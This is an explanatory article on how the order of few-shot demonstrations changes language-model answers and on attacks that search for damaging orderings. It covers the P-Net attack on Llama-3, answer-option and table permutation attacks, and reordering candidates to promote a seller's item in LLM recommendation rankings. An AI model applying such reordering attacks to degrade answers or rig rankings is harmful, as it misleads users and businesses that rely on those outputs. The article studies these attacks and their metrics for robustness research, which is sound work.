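# Adversarial ordering of few-shot examples and training language models to withstand it

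## How few-shot prompting works and why example order can change the answer

Few-shot prompting sets a language model a task by placing a few worked examples in its input, ahead of the case it has to handle. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, and after several examples of one kind it tends to continue in the same way. The method needs no retraining, but it has the known weakness that the same examples in a different order can produce a different answer. Anyone who controls the prompt can therefore choose a harmful order on purpose. *PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an attack, and researchers have tried several ways of training models to withstand it.

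The following illustrative prompt asks for the sentiment of a film review and gives three examples, A, B and C, in two orders.

| Place in the prompt | Order ABC | Order BCA |
|---|---|---|
| First | A. Review: The plot drags from the opening scene. Sentiment: negative | B. Review: A warm and funny film. Sentiment: positive |
| Second | B. Review: A warm and funny film. Sentiment: positive | C. Review: I would happily watch it again. Sentiment: positive |
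| Third | C. Review: I would happily watch it again. Sentiment: positive | A. Review: The plot drags from the opening scene. Sentiment: negative |
| Last | Review: Clever, but cold. Sentiment: | Review: Clever, but cold. Sentiment: |

Only the order of the three examples changes. Each review keeps its label, the wording is identical, and the review to classify stays at the end. A person would learn the same thing about labelling reviews from either version, but a model may answer "positive" to one and "negative" to the other.

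A *demonstration* is a worked example in a prompt, with both input and output. The *query* is the new input that follows the demonstrations. A *shot* is one demonstration, so the prompt above is a 3-shot prompt. An *ordering*, or permutation, is one arrangement of a fixed set of demonstrations. A set of n demonstrations has n! orderings, because any of the n can go first, any of the remaining n − 1 second, and so on. Three demonstrations have 6 orderings and five have 120, but ten have 3,628,800, so experimenters have to sample from them. In the notation of *Towards Order Fairness* (2026), $q_\pi$ is the prompt with the demonstrations in ordering π, followed by the query. A model is order-sensitive when the probability it gives to some answer y differs between two orderings π and π′ of the same set, so that $P(y \mid q_\pi) \neq P(y \mid q_{\pi'})$.

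In *in-context learning*, a model does a task from demonstrations in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used the term in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* to describe how OpenAI's GPT-3 did tasks. They typically gave it between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as its input could hold. They contrasted this with fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training on a dataset for the task. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weight matrices and trains small additions to them. In the experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, it did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets.

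### The causal mask

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Most language models are transformers, networks that revise these vectors in a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention lets tokens influence one another. For each token, it scores the other tokens for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the tokens' vectors in those proportions. The result is the token's new vector, called its *representation*, which the next layer takes as input.

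Models that write text one token at a time usually restrict attention with a *causal mask*: each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In practice the model adds a mask term to the scores before it turns them into weights. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, write the term for token i attending to token j as

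$$\text{Mask}_i[j] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

The weights come from the exponentials of the scores, and the exponential of −∞ is zero, so a later token gets no weight.

In order ABC, demonstration A comes first, so its tokens can attend only to one another. The model computes A's representations in every layer without B and C. In order BCA, the same tokens come third and can attend to all three demonstrations. The vector for A's label, "negative", therefore includes information from two positive reviews and differs from the vector in order ABC. Nothing later in the prompt can remove this difference, because later tokens can use earlier representations but cannot change them.

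The mask affects the query because the query attends to representations of the demonstrations, and those depend on the order. This happens even though the query comes last and can attend to every demonstration under either ordering.

Some arithmetic shows how. Suppose, as a simplification, that each demonstration and the query is a single token, with vectors a, b, c and q, and that every token spreads its attention evenly over whatever the mask allows. After one layer the query's vector is (a + b + c + q)/4 in both prompts, since a sum is the same in any order. But A's own vector is now a where it came first and (a + b + c)/3 where it came third. In the second layer the query averages these new vectors, and the results differ:

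- Order ABC: (25a + 13b + 7c + 3q)/48
- Order BCA: (7a + 25b + 13c + 3q)/48

A's share of the query's final vector falls from 52% to 15%, even though A's content is unchanged. Real models learn uneven weights and do much more between attention steps, but the structure is the same. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* that attention is a sum and loses order by itself, but the mask restores order once a model applies several layers in series.

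The tilt towards the front in this example reflects a general effect of causal masking. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that under a causal mask, the cumulative weight on the first token tends to one as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text's content. Early tokens influence later ones both directly and through every token in between. The theorem covers attention-only networks of unlimited depth, so it gives the direction of the effect but not its size in a working model.

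### Positional encodings

Order also affects the model through positional encoding, a signal of where each token stands, which designers add so that the model can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". GPT-2 adds a position-specific vector to each token's own vector. Llama models and many others use rotary encoding, which rotates the two vectors whose product gives an attention score, each by an angle proportional to its token's position. The rotations partly cancel in the product, so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens. Moving A from first place to third brings it closer to the query, which would change the scores between them even if A's representation stayed the same.

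Wu and colleagues show that rotary encoding favours nearby tokens within a single layer, while the mask favours early tokens over many layers. These opposing effects explain why order can matter, but they are not enough to predict which position in a prompt will matter most in a given model, or which ordering will perform badly.

Xiang and colleagues took ten demonstrations, moved the first one toward the end one position at a time while keeping the others in order, and compared the final-layer representation of one token inside it at each position. Across 100 repetitions with Llama-2-7B-chat, the average similarity between positions fell as low as about 0.553, while it mostly stayed above 0.90 in a model whose input tokens can all attend to one another. The representation at the first position differed most from the rest, as the mask account predicts, because the first demonstration is the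 only one that cannot attend to any other. The test does not fully separate the effect of the mask from that of positional encoding, because moving a demonstration changes both its positional encoding and what it can attend to.

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tests the mask more directly, on a related problem. It gave 21 models reading-comprehension questions made up of a passage, a question and four answer options. Average accuracy was 69.26% with the passage first and 54.54% with the passage last, where the mask keeps the options from attending to it. When Ok and Lee kept the passage first but blocked only the attention from options to passage, accuracy fell to 42.46%. That is lower than with the passage last, so the blocking probably did some damage of its own. Copying the options' representations from the passage-first prompts into the passage-last prompts raised accuracy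 by 6.0 points. Together these results are good evidence that the mask can cause order effects. The size of the effects may not carry over to demonstrations, because an answer option is hard to judge without the passage, whereas a labelled review is complete by itself.

A model with a causal mask can evidently learn to be almost unaffected by the order of its examples, at least on a narrow and well-defined problem. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a causal model for statistical prediction tasks that was tested on sets of 20 data points, each in ten different orders. The model's predictions barely changed between orders and stayed close to those of the ideal predictor.

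### When order carries no information

Sensitivity to order is a fault only where the order is uninformative. The formal condition is *exchangeability*. Examples z₁, …, zₙ are exchangeable if their joint probability is the same in every order:

$$p(z_1, \dots, z_n) = p(z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, z_{\sigma(n)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \sigma$$

Examples drawn independently from one source always meet this condition. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, illustrate this with a clinical trial of a headache drug, designed so that the order in which patients are observed does not affect the outcomes. They also note that demonstrations in few-shot prompting are typically treated as independent draws, and that many influential papers assume this without stating it.

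If the examples and the new case are exchangeable, a correct prediction cannot depend on the order of the examples. The probability of the new case given the examples is the joint probability of the examples and the new case, divided by the joint probability of the examples alone. Shuffling the examples changes neither joint probability, so the ratio stays the same. In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) likewise state that shuffling the input–label pairs in a prompt must not change the label predicted for the input that follows. Language models often break this requirement. Using simple synthetic data, Falck and colleagues tested a related property that every exchangeable predictor must have, and found that Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated it in some settings.

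Some prompts are not exchangeable. A week of temperature readings loses information when shuffled, and so does a list in which a later entry corrects an earlier one. Worked solutions to mathematics problems are a less obvious case. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) arranged such solutions so that each led smoothly to the next, and gained up to 5.42 percentage points on one mathematics task with 64 demonstrations. The order helped the models use the demonstrations, but it gave no evidence about the right answer to the query, which is the same however the solutions are arranged. If a model answers correctly with one order and incorrectly with another, the incorrect answer is therefore still the model's mistake.

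### From the first measurements to recent ones

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) drew attention to the problem in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*. They took four examples from SST-2, a standard dataset of film-review sentiment, and tested all 24 orderings on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. Some orderings scored above 85%, while others scored around 50%, no better than guessing between two labels. With most of the failing prompts, the model gave one label far too often.

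Larger models were generally less sensitive to example order, but the improvement was uneven. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, barely changed with order on SST-2 but still varied a lot on a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Good orderings also didn't carry over between models. One that scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 scored 51.6% on the next size down, and the rankings of the 24 orderings for two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. This suggests that poor results depend on how a particular model responds to an ordering, rather than on the examples or their order alone.

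More recently, *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reordering a fixed set of demonstrations shifts accuracy almost as much as swapping in a different set. The average standard deviation was 0.0197 for reordering and 0.0225 for swapping. The study tested models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, plus GPT-5-nano, but not the leading commercial systems of the time. A spread of about two percentage points is far smaller than the early results would suggest. Adding more demonstrations does not reliably reduce the spread. Chung and colleagues found that the spread across five random orderings stayed low on classification tasks but grew with the number of demonstrations on reasoning tasks with worked solutions.

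Even when overall accuracy varies little between orderings, many individual answers can change. If a new ordering turns twenty right answers wrong and twenty wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though forty answers have changed. *Towards Order Fairness* tested Llama-3.2-3B on eight random orders of each input and found that the results for a large share of inputs varied with the order.

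## Attacks that search for the most damaging order

An attacker can choose a different ordering for each query, and needs only one that spoils the answer to that query. Chen and colleagues describe a contest between a malicious user, who wants the model to answer badly, and the company that provides the model. The user may reorder the demonstrations but may not edit, add or remove any, or change the query.

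Every demonstration in a reordering attack is genuine and has its correct output. A filter that looks for the meaningless strings of characters or hidden instructions used in many other attacks would therefore not catch it. Chen and colleagues conclude that providers would have difficulty detecting the attack. That is plausible for a single prompt, but a user who submitted the same six demonstrations in hundreds of different orders would stand out in the provider's logs.

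### The attack success rate

To decide whether an attack has worked on a query, Chen and colleagues compare the query's score under the attacker's ordering with its average score over all orderings. The attack succeeds if the loss, as a fraction of the average, reaches a threshold δ. The *attack success rate* (ASR) on a set D of queries is the share on which it succeeds:

$$\text{ASR}(D, \delta) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i=1}^{|D|} \mathbb{I}\left(\frac{\mu_i - \omega_i}{\mu_i} \ge \delta\right)$$

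Here $\mu_i$ is the average score of query i over all n! orderings, and $\omega_i$ is its score under the attacker's ordering. $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has three demonstrations, and the answers to one query get the following invented scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Ordering | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
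| Score | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The average is 2.70/6 = 0.45. An attacker who picks BCA causes a loss of (0.45 − 0.20)/0.45, or 56%. This attack succeeds at δ = 50% but not at δ = 60%. An attacker who picks CBA causes a loss of 11% and fails at both thresholds.

A success rate is hard to interpret without its threshold δ. The lowest score can never exceed the average, so at δ = 0 an attacker who finds the worst ordering succeeds by definition, even against a model whose scores never change. The success rate also depends on the type of score. If answers are scored as right or wrong, a query that the model gets right in five of six orderings has an average score of 5/6 and a worst score of 0, which is a 100% loss and counts as a success at every threshold. Because the loss is relative, a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 counts as much as a fall from 0.80 to 0.40.

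### Exhaustive and neural search

Exhaustive search runs the model on every ordering of a query's demonstrations and keeps the one with the lowest score. It always finds the worst ordering, so its success rate is an upper bound for any attack that only reorders demonstrations. A query with n demonstrations takes n! runs, which is 2 for two demonstrations, 720 for six and 40,320 for eight. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited attempts to measure this bound.

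Neural search replaces these trials with a network's prediction. Chen and colleagues train a small permutation-proposal network (P-Net) that takes the demonstrations, the query and the correct answer and produces an ordering. During training, the language model processes the reordered prompt, and the training procedure updates P-Net's weights to raise the language model's loss, which is higher when the model assigns the correct answer a lower probability. Once trained, P-Net proposes one ordering per query, so the attacker sends a single prompt instead of n! of them.

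Exhaustive search needs only the model's outputs, which any paying user can get, but training P-Net requires the language model's weights to calculate how a change in the ordering would affect the loss. An attacker could train P-Net on an open model and hope that its orderings also damage a closed one. However, Lu and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between the rankings of orderings for two sizes of GPT-3, which suggests that damaging orderings may not transfer between models.

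### The experiment on Llama-3

Chen and colleagues tried both attacks on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They used a dialogue task, CurDial, and a question-answering task, TellMeWhy, both from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks with written instructions. They tested 100 samples of each, with two to six demonstrations per prompt. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words an answer shares with a reference answer, in the same order but not necessarily side by side.

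At δ = 50%, exhaustive search succeeded on over 50% of the samples in one task and over 80% in the other. Neural search came close to these rates across the different numbers of demonstrations. With six demonstrations, P-Net chose one of 720 possible orderings. The harmful orderings for this model therefore apparently follow a pattern that a small network can learn, at least when its input includes the correct answer.

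Adding demonstrations generally raised the model's average score but could lower its score under the worst orderings. In a later experiment in the same work, Llama-3-8B was given ordinary fine-tuning on other tasks and then tested on CurDial. Its average score rose from 57.9 with two demonstrations to 62.9 with four, while the average of each query's lowest score fell from 43.4 to 21.3. On TellMeWhy, the average stayed at 51.1 and the worst-case figure fell from 42.0 to 17.5. Part of the fall is due to the search itself, because four demonstrations have 24 possible orderings and two have only two, so the lowest score is taken from a larger set.

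The abstract gives the success rate as "nearly 80%" and the introduction as over 80%. Both figures appear to come from the more vulnerable of the two tasks at δ = 50%. The same attack worked on little more than half of the samples in the other task, so 80% is a poor summary even of this one experiment. Chen and colleagues do not specify how many demonstrations the figure applies to.

An earlier workshop version, *Simple Permutations Can Fool Llama* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024), reports an even higher success rate of nearly 100% and describes the attack as imperceptible to humans. Its abstract does not give the threshold, task or number of demonstrations behind that figure. A rate near 100% would be alarming only if the threshold were high, so the drop to 80% in the later version is not evidence that the attack became weaker or that Llama models became more robust.

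### Who could use such an attack

The attacker in these experiments knows the correct answer to every query. Exhaustive search uses that answer to score the outputs, and P-Net takes it as an input even after training. A real attacker would often lack it, and the reported rates don't measure how well either search would work without it. On a right-or-wrong task, such an attacker could still look for an ordering that changes the model's usual answer, which would do harm whenever the usual answer is correct.

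The motive is even weaker, because a user who sends a badly ordered prompt is the only person who gets a bad answer. There are exceptions, such as a company that orders the demonstrations to make a rival's model look poor in a published comparison. But the attack generally makes more sense for somebody who controls the order in prompts that other people depend on.

One such person is the author of a shared prompt template, in which the same demonstrations precede every user's query. This attacker can't tailor the order to each query and has to settle for one ordering that does badly on the whole. For any set of queries, the average score under the worst single ordering is at least as high as the average of each query's own lowest score:

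$$\min_{\pi} \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i} g_i(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i} \min_{\pi} g_i(\pi)$$

where $g_i(\pi)$ is the score of query i under ordering π. The attack on a template is therefore weaker, perhaps much weaker. If accuracies follow a roughly normal distribution, the worst of 128 random orderings would lie about 2.6 standard deviations below the mean. With the average spread of about 2 percentage points that Li and colleagues measured, that is a loss of about 5 points. This would matter to a business that relies on the template, but it is nothing like halving the score on most queries.

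However, a template attack would be easy to prepare. Li and colleagues looked for good orderings by scoring up to 128 random ones on a separate set of labelled examples, and the results levelled off at about 250 examples. An attacker could do the same but keep the lowest-scoring ordering, without seeing any user's query. The labelled examples would have to come from the target task, because the best ordering for one mathematics dataset did about as well as a random ordering on another.

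Retrieval systems also control order. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a store of documents and places the passages it finds in the prompt, and some systems choose demonstrations the same way. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) considers an adversary who rewrites the passages between the search and the assembly of the prompt, for instance through a compromised cache or by editing the stored documents. Someone with the same access could reorder the passages instead, but false text can do more damage than true text in a bad order. Reordering would therefore be useful mainly where the system verifies the content of the passages but does not check their order.

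Attackers can also interfere with retrieval. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a class of attacks on the query, the ranking or the retrieval program that bring the attacker's preferred evidence into the prompt. Their purpose is to change which passages the model receives, and any change in the order of the passages is secondary.

There appears to be no documented case of a demonstration-ordering attack on a deployed system. Promptfoo's vulnerability catalogue has an entry for the attack, *ICL Permutation Exploit*, which classes it as reported by a paper, with no documented independent reproduction. The entry has an internal identifier but no CVE number, which is assigned to publicly registered software flaws. It also lists the attack as needing only black-box access, meaning no access to the model's weights. This is true of exhaustive search but not of training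 P-Net.

### Attacks on answer options, tables and rankings

Attacks on other kinds of order have had larger effects, and in one case the attacker is more believable. In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024) reordered the options in multiple-choice questions until the model chose a wrong one. Four options have only 24 orders, so trying them all takes little compute. Accuracy after the attack is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every order. The results on MMLU, a broad benchmark of exam-style questions, were as follows.

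| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 40.91% | 6.17% |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.68% | 33.16% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.81% | 40.39% |

Zong and colleagues stress that many of the models they tested fell below chance, which is 25% with four options. That comparison is harsh, because a model guessing independently in each order would almost never be right in all 24 orders. With two options, random guessing would be right in both orders 25% of the time. Llama-2-7B did worse than that on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, scoring 8.23%. A strong preference for one position would explain this, since a model that always picks the first option is never right in both orders.

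A preference for certain positions only partly explains why order matters. When Zong and colleagues always put the correct option in the same place, Llama-2-7B's accuracy ranged from 30.69% in third place to 60.02% in first. When they rotated the options so that the correct one appeared in each place once, the model answered 27.26% of questions correctly in every rotation. It answered only 6.17% correctly in all 24 possible orders. Since they always took the model's most probable option as its answer, random sampling cannot explain the drop. The arrangement of the wrong options must also affect the choice.

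They also tested remedies. Taking the most common answer over all orders restored Llama-2-70B's accuracy to 65.37%, but Llama-2-7B's to only 33.64%, and required up to 24 times as much computation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on questions with permuted options raised its accuracy under attack from 7.98% to 47.73%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to only 15.02%.

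Moving the answer options changes the letter of the correct answer, so a preference for one letter is enough to make the model fail. These figures therefore don't estimate the effect of reordering demonstrations, which leaves the correct output unchanged. Both attacks, however, require knowing the correct answer.

Two attacks from 2026 relax that requirement. In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model a question about a table and searched for the most damaging order of the table's rows and columns. They kept the header row first and removed questions whose answers depend on the order, such as those about the last row. A table with eight data rows and eight columns has 8! × 8! arrangements, about 1.6 billion, which is far too many to try. Their method starts from a blend of many arrangements, adjusts the blend step by step to raise the model's loss, and converts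 the result into a single real arrangement. Unlike P-Net, it runs a new search for each table.

Dong and colleagues mainly used the correct answer to calculate the loss, but they also tested a version that doesn't need it, which maximizes the difference between the model's outputs for the original and rearranged tables. The search requires an open model, but the arrangements it found also worked on other families of models, and closed models were vulnerable too. Demonstration orderings, by contrast, transfer poorly between GPT models. Tables may be different because a reader has to match each cell with its row and column, and some layouts could make this harder for any model that reads the table as a single line of text.

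A seller could attack a recommendation system to move a product higher in its list. In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) studied language models that receive a user's history and 25 candidate items in one prompt and rank the items. The attacker picks an item labelled as irrelevant to the user, submits the candidates in up to 50 random orders, and keeps the order that gives the item its best rank. The search requires only the returned rankings, not the model's weights or a correct answer.

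The main measure is the share of such items that normally rank outside the top five but enter it under at least one of the orders tried. For a model based on Llama-3.2-3B, this share was 12% on film recommendations from the MovieLens dataset. On Amazon book recommendations, it reached 57% for the most vulnerable model. A comparison model designed to ignore the order of the candidates scored 0% on MovieLens, so the promotions there come from the order. Across versions of the Qwen3 model with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, vulnerability did not decline steadily with size. Models whose rankings varied more under random shuffling were also easier to attack, so operators can estimate the risk without running the attack.

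The attacker in this study is a client who sends a list to a ranking service and sees the result. The attack becomes useful when somebody else relies on the service's ranking as impartial, such as a marketplace that lets sellers submit the candidate lists. A client who only displays the ranking on its own site could move the item up by hand. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on models they had fine-tuned themselves, not on a commercial service.

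## What a worst-case order score measures

A "worst-case" score of 46% can mean either that a model scores 46% with one ordering of the demonstrations used for every query in the test set, or that it averages 46% when each query gets the ordering that is worst for it. The *worst-case score* that Chen and colleagues report is the second, per-query kind.

The two can differ widely. Suppose a model answers five queries under all six orderings of three demonstrations, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

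| Query | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Every ordering scores 80%, so the worst single ordering does too. The worst-case score is 20%, because the model gets only query 1 right in all six orderings. An attacker who had to choose one order for a shared template couldn't lower accuracy below 80%, but one who could choose a different order for each query could make the model get four of the five wrong.

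With right-or-wrong scoring, the worst-case score is the share of queries that the model gets right in every ordering, so it depends on where the errors fall as well as how many there are. The table contains six wrong answers. If all six belonged to one query, every ordering would still score 80%, but the worst-case score would now be 80% too. If five of them fell under one ordering, one for each query, both measures would be zero.

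Much of the earlier literature, including the work of Lu and colleagues, concerns single orderings. *Batch-ICL* (2024) reports results for all orderings of two to five demonstrations on SST-2, and accuracy under the worst one was close to guessing for every model size. Li and colleagues also report the spread between single orderings, which would be zero for the table above. To apply the same ordering to different sets of demonstrations, they first put each set in a default order, alphabetical for generation tasks and grouped by label for classification, and then rearranged every set in the same way.

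*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) applies something close to the per-query measure to wording instead of order. Its benchmark contains several paraphrases of each query. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with the worst wordings, 45.48 points below its score with the best. The gap between the best and worst wordings is much wider than the difference a user would usually notice between two ordinary phrasings.

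### More orderings, lower scores

The worst-case score can fall sharply just because there are more orderings to search. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering a query correctly under each ordering, independently of the others. The chance that it answers correctly under all n! orderings of n demonstrations is $0.9^{n!}$.

| Demonstrations | Orderings | Expected accuracy of each ordering | Expected worst-case score |
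|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 90% | 81% |
| 3 | 6 | 90% | 53% |
| 4 | 24 | 90% | 8% |
| 5 | 120 | 90% | 0.0003% |

An attacker gains from the extra orderings, so the fall in the worst-case score matters for security, but it is poor evidence that a model uses four demonstrations less reliably than two. A fairer comparison would take the lowest score over the same number of orderings for both. Comparisons between two models are safer, as long as both are tested with the same number of demonstrations and the same orderings.

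Real errors are far from independent. Chen and colleagues also tried every ordering with the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on CoLA, which asks whether an English sentence is acceptable. The table compares their results with the worst-case score that independent errors would produce at the same average accuracy.

| Demonstrations | Average score | Worst-case score if errors were independent | Measured worst-case score |
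|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.0 | 38.4 | 58.0 |
| 3 | 61.9 | 5.6 | 52.0 |
| 4 | 63.3 | 0.002 | 45.8 |

The measured score falls by about six points with each added demonstration. If errors in different orders were independent, it would have fallen almost to zero, so most queries are evidently easy or hard for the model in nearly any order.

If every answer scores 0 or 1, the two figures measured with four demonstrations imply that the model answers about 46% of queries correctly in all 24 orderings. These queries contribute 45.8 points of the average, so the other 54.2% must contribute the remaining 17.5. The model therefore answers those correctly in 17.5/54.2, or about 32%, of their orderings on average.

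That group includes both queries the model never gets right and queries whose result depends on the order. Chen and colleagues also report the average of each query's best score, which was 78.1 on CoLA with four demonstrations. So about 22% of queries are wrong in every ordering, and the rest of the group, 32% of all queries, are right in some orderings and wrong in others. On these order-dependent queries, a random ordering gives the right answer about 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

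This three-way split is only approximate, partly because the best-case figures do not quite fit the rest. Two demonstrations have only two orderings, so the average must be the midpoint of the best and worst scores. On CoLA the midpoint is about 61, close to the reported average of 62.0, but on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, it is 61.4 and the reported average is 58.0. The best-case figures may come from a different sample of queries. The test sets were also small, and with 100 queries a score of 45.8% has a standard error of about five points.

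A reordering attack can succeed only on the order-dependent queries. When answers are scored as right or wrong, it succeeds on all of them at any threshold δ, so the attack success rate on CoLA would be about 32% whether δ were 1% or 100%. The threshold separates mild from severe damage only when answers can earn partial credit, as they do with ROUGE-L on longer texts.

The attack success rate is also undefined for queries that the model always gets wrong, because the formula divides by the average score, which is zero for these queries. Experimenters can count them as failed attacks, which gives a rate of about 32% in the CoLA example, or leave them out, which raises it to about 41%. Either choice is valid, but published rates are hard to compare unless both papers state which one they used.

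### When there are too many orderings to try

*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) states that trying every ordering becomes computationally intractable at ten demonstrations. Chen and colleagues nevertheless report worst-case scores for up to 64 demonstrations. With 64 there are about 10⁸⁹ orderings, so they can only have searched a tiny fraction of them, and they do not state how many they tried.

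The lowest score in a sample can never be below the true lowest score, so sampling understates the damage that an unlimited attacker could do. How much it misses depends on how rare the bad orderings are. If a share b of a query's orderings give a wrong answer, the chance that m random orderings include at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - b)^m$$

If a query fails in 5% of its orderings, testing 20 random orderings has a 64% chance of finding a failure, but the chance is only 18% if the query fails in 1%. With eight orderings, these chances drop to 34% and 8%. A worst-case score from a sample therefore means little without the sample size, and studies that use different sample sizes measure slightly different things.

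Sampling may also explain why the worst-case score levels off as demonstrations are added. For the ordinarily fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, the score averaged over four tasks dropped from 49.4 with two demonstrations to 30.6 with four, then stayed between 19 and 22 from eight demonstrations to 64. If Chen and colleagues tried the same number of orderings at each of the larger sizes, the search stopped growing and could no longer lower the score by covering more orderings. This plateau is not good evidence that order stops becoming more dangerous as demonstrations are added.

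Randomness in the model's output can also lower the minimum score. Language models often choose each token randomly from the likely candidates, so 24 runs of the same prompt can give different answers. The lowest of the 24 scores would then be below the average even if order had no effect. Xiang and colleagues and Zong and colleagues avoid this by always taking the most probable output. An experimenter who keeps the random choice needs a control that runs one ordering as many times as there are orderings in the main test.

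### Measures of agreement between orderings

A worst-case score treats a query that fails in one ordering the same as a query that fails in all of them. Researchers use other measures to find out how much the answers vary, and most of these start by counting how often the model gives each answer. Let $f_j(a)$ be the share of orderings in which the model gives answer a to query j, $L_j$ the correct answer, and M the number of queries.

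Xiang and colleagues first take the most common answer to each query across its orderings. The *majority-vote accuracy* is the share of queries for which this answer is right. It estimates how well an operator would do by running several orderings and using the most common answer. Their two sensitivity measures cover only V, the set of queries for which that answer is right.

The *partial correct ratio* is the share of those queries for which at least one ordering gives a wrong answer:

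$$\text{Partial correct ratio} = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{j \in V} \mathbb{I}\big(f_j(L_j) < 1\big)$$

It shows how many of the model's apparent successes depend on the order. *Answer entropy* shows how widely the answers to the same queries scatter:

$$\text{Entropy} = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{j \in V} \Big( -\sum_{a} f_j(a) \log_2 f_j(a) \Big)$$

A query adds 0 to the sum if all its orderings give the same answer, and 1 if they split evenly between two answers. The inner sum omits answers that never occur.

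*Towards Order Fairness* introduces two measures that include every query. The *consistency rate* is the share of orderings that give a query's most common answer, averaged over queries. The *overconfidence rate* is the share that give its most common wrong answer, averaged in the same way:

$$\text{Consistency rate} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_{a} f_j(a)$$

$$\text{Overconfidence rate} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_{a \neq L_j} f_j(a)$$

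The consistency rate measures how stable a model's answers are, right or wrong. The overconfidence rate measures how far the model settles on one particular mistake, so a query with no wrong answers adds 0 to it.

Take a query with eight orderings, of which five give the right answer and three share one wrong answer. Its accuracy is 5/8, or 62.5%, and its worst-case score is 0. The majority vote is right, so the query belongs to V, and it counts as partially correct because some orderings fail. Its entropy is

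$$-\tfrac{5}{8}\log_2\tfrac{5}{8} - \tfrac{3}{8}\log_2\tfrac{3}{8} \approx 0.95$$

Its consistency rate is 62.5% and its overconfidence rate is 37.5%. The table compares it with four other queries.

| Answers in eight orderings | Accuracy | Worst-case score | Partially correct | Entropy | Consistency rate | Overconfidence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 right | 100% | 1 | No | 0 | 100% | 0% |
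| 5 right, 3 sharing one wrong answer | 62.5% | 0 | Yes | 0.95 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 5 right, 3 different wrong answers | 62.5% | 0 | Yes | 1.55 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 right, 5 sharing one wrong answer | 37.5% | 0 | Left out | Left out | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 8 sharing one wrong answer | 0% | 0 | Left out | Left out | 100% | 100% |

The last four queries have the same worst-case score, and the middle three have the same consistency rate. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a perfect consistency rate. *Towards Order Fairness* reports a case from a version of Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned on reordered prompts. The model was asked how many rodents a shop had in three cages of ten hamsters and three cages of five guinea pigs. It answered 30 in all eight orderings, but the correct answer is 45.

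The partial correct ratio can mislead in a similar way because it leaves out the queries on which the majority vote is wrong. Xiang and colleagues tested Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model, with all 24 orderings of four demonstrations on SST-5, which asks for the sentiment of a film review on a five-step scale. The partial correct ratio was only 2.5%, which looks excellent, but the majority vote was right on just 32.6% of the queries, so the ratio left out about two thirds of them.

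Together, though, the two figures give the worst-case score. A query that is right in every ordering always wins its vote, so on a right-or-wrong task

$$\text{Worst-case score} = \text{majority-vote accuracy} \times (1 - \text{partial correct ratio})$$

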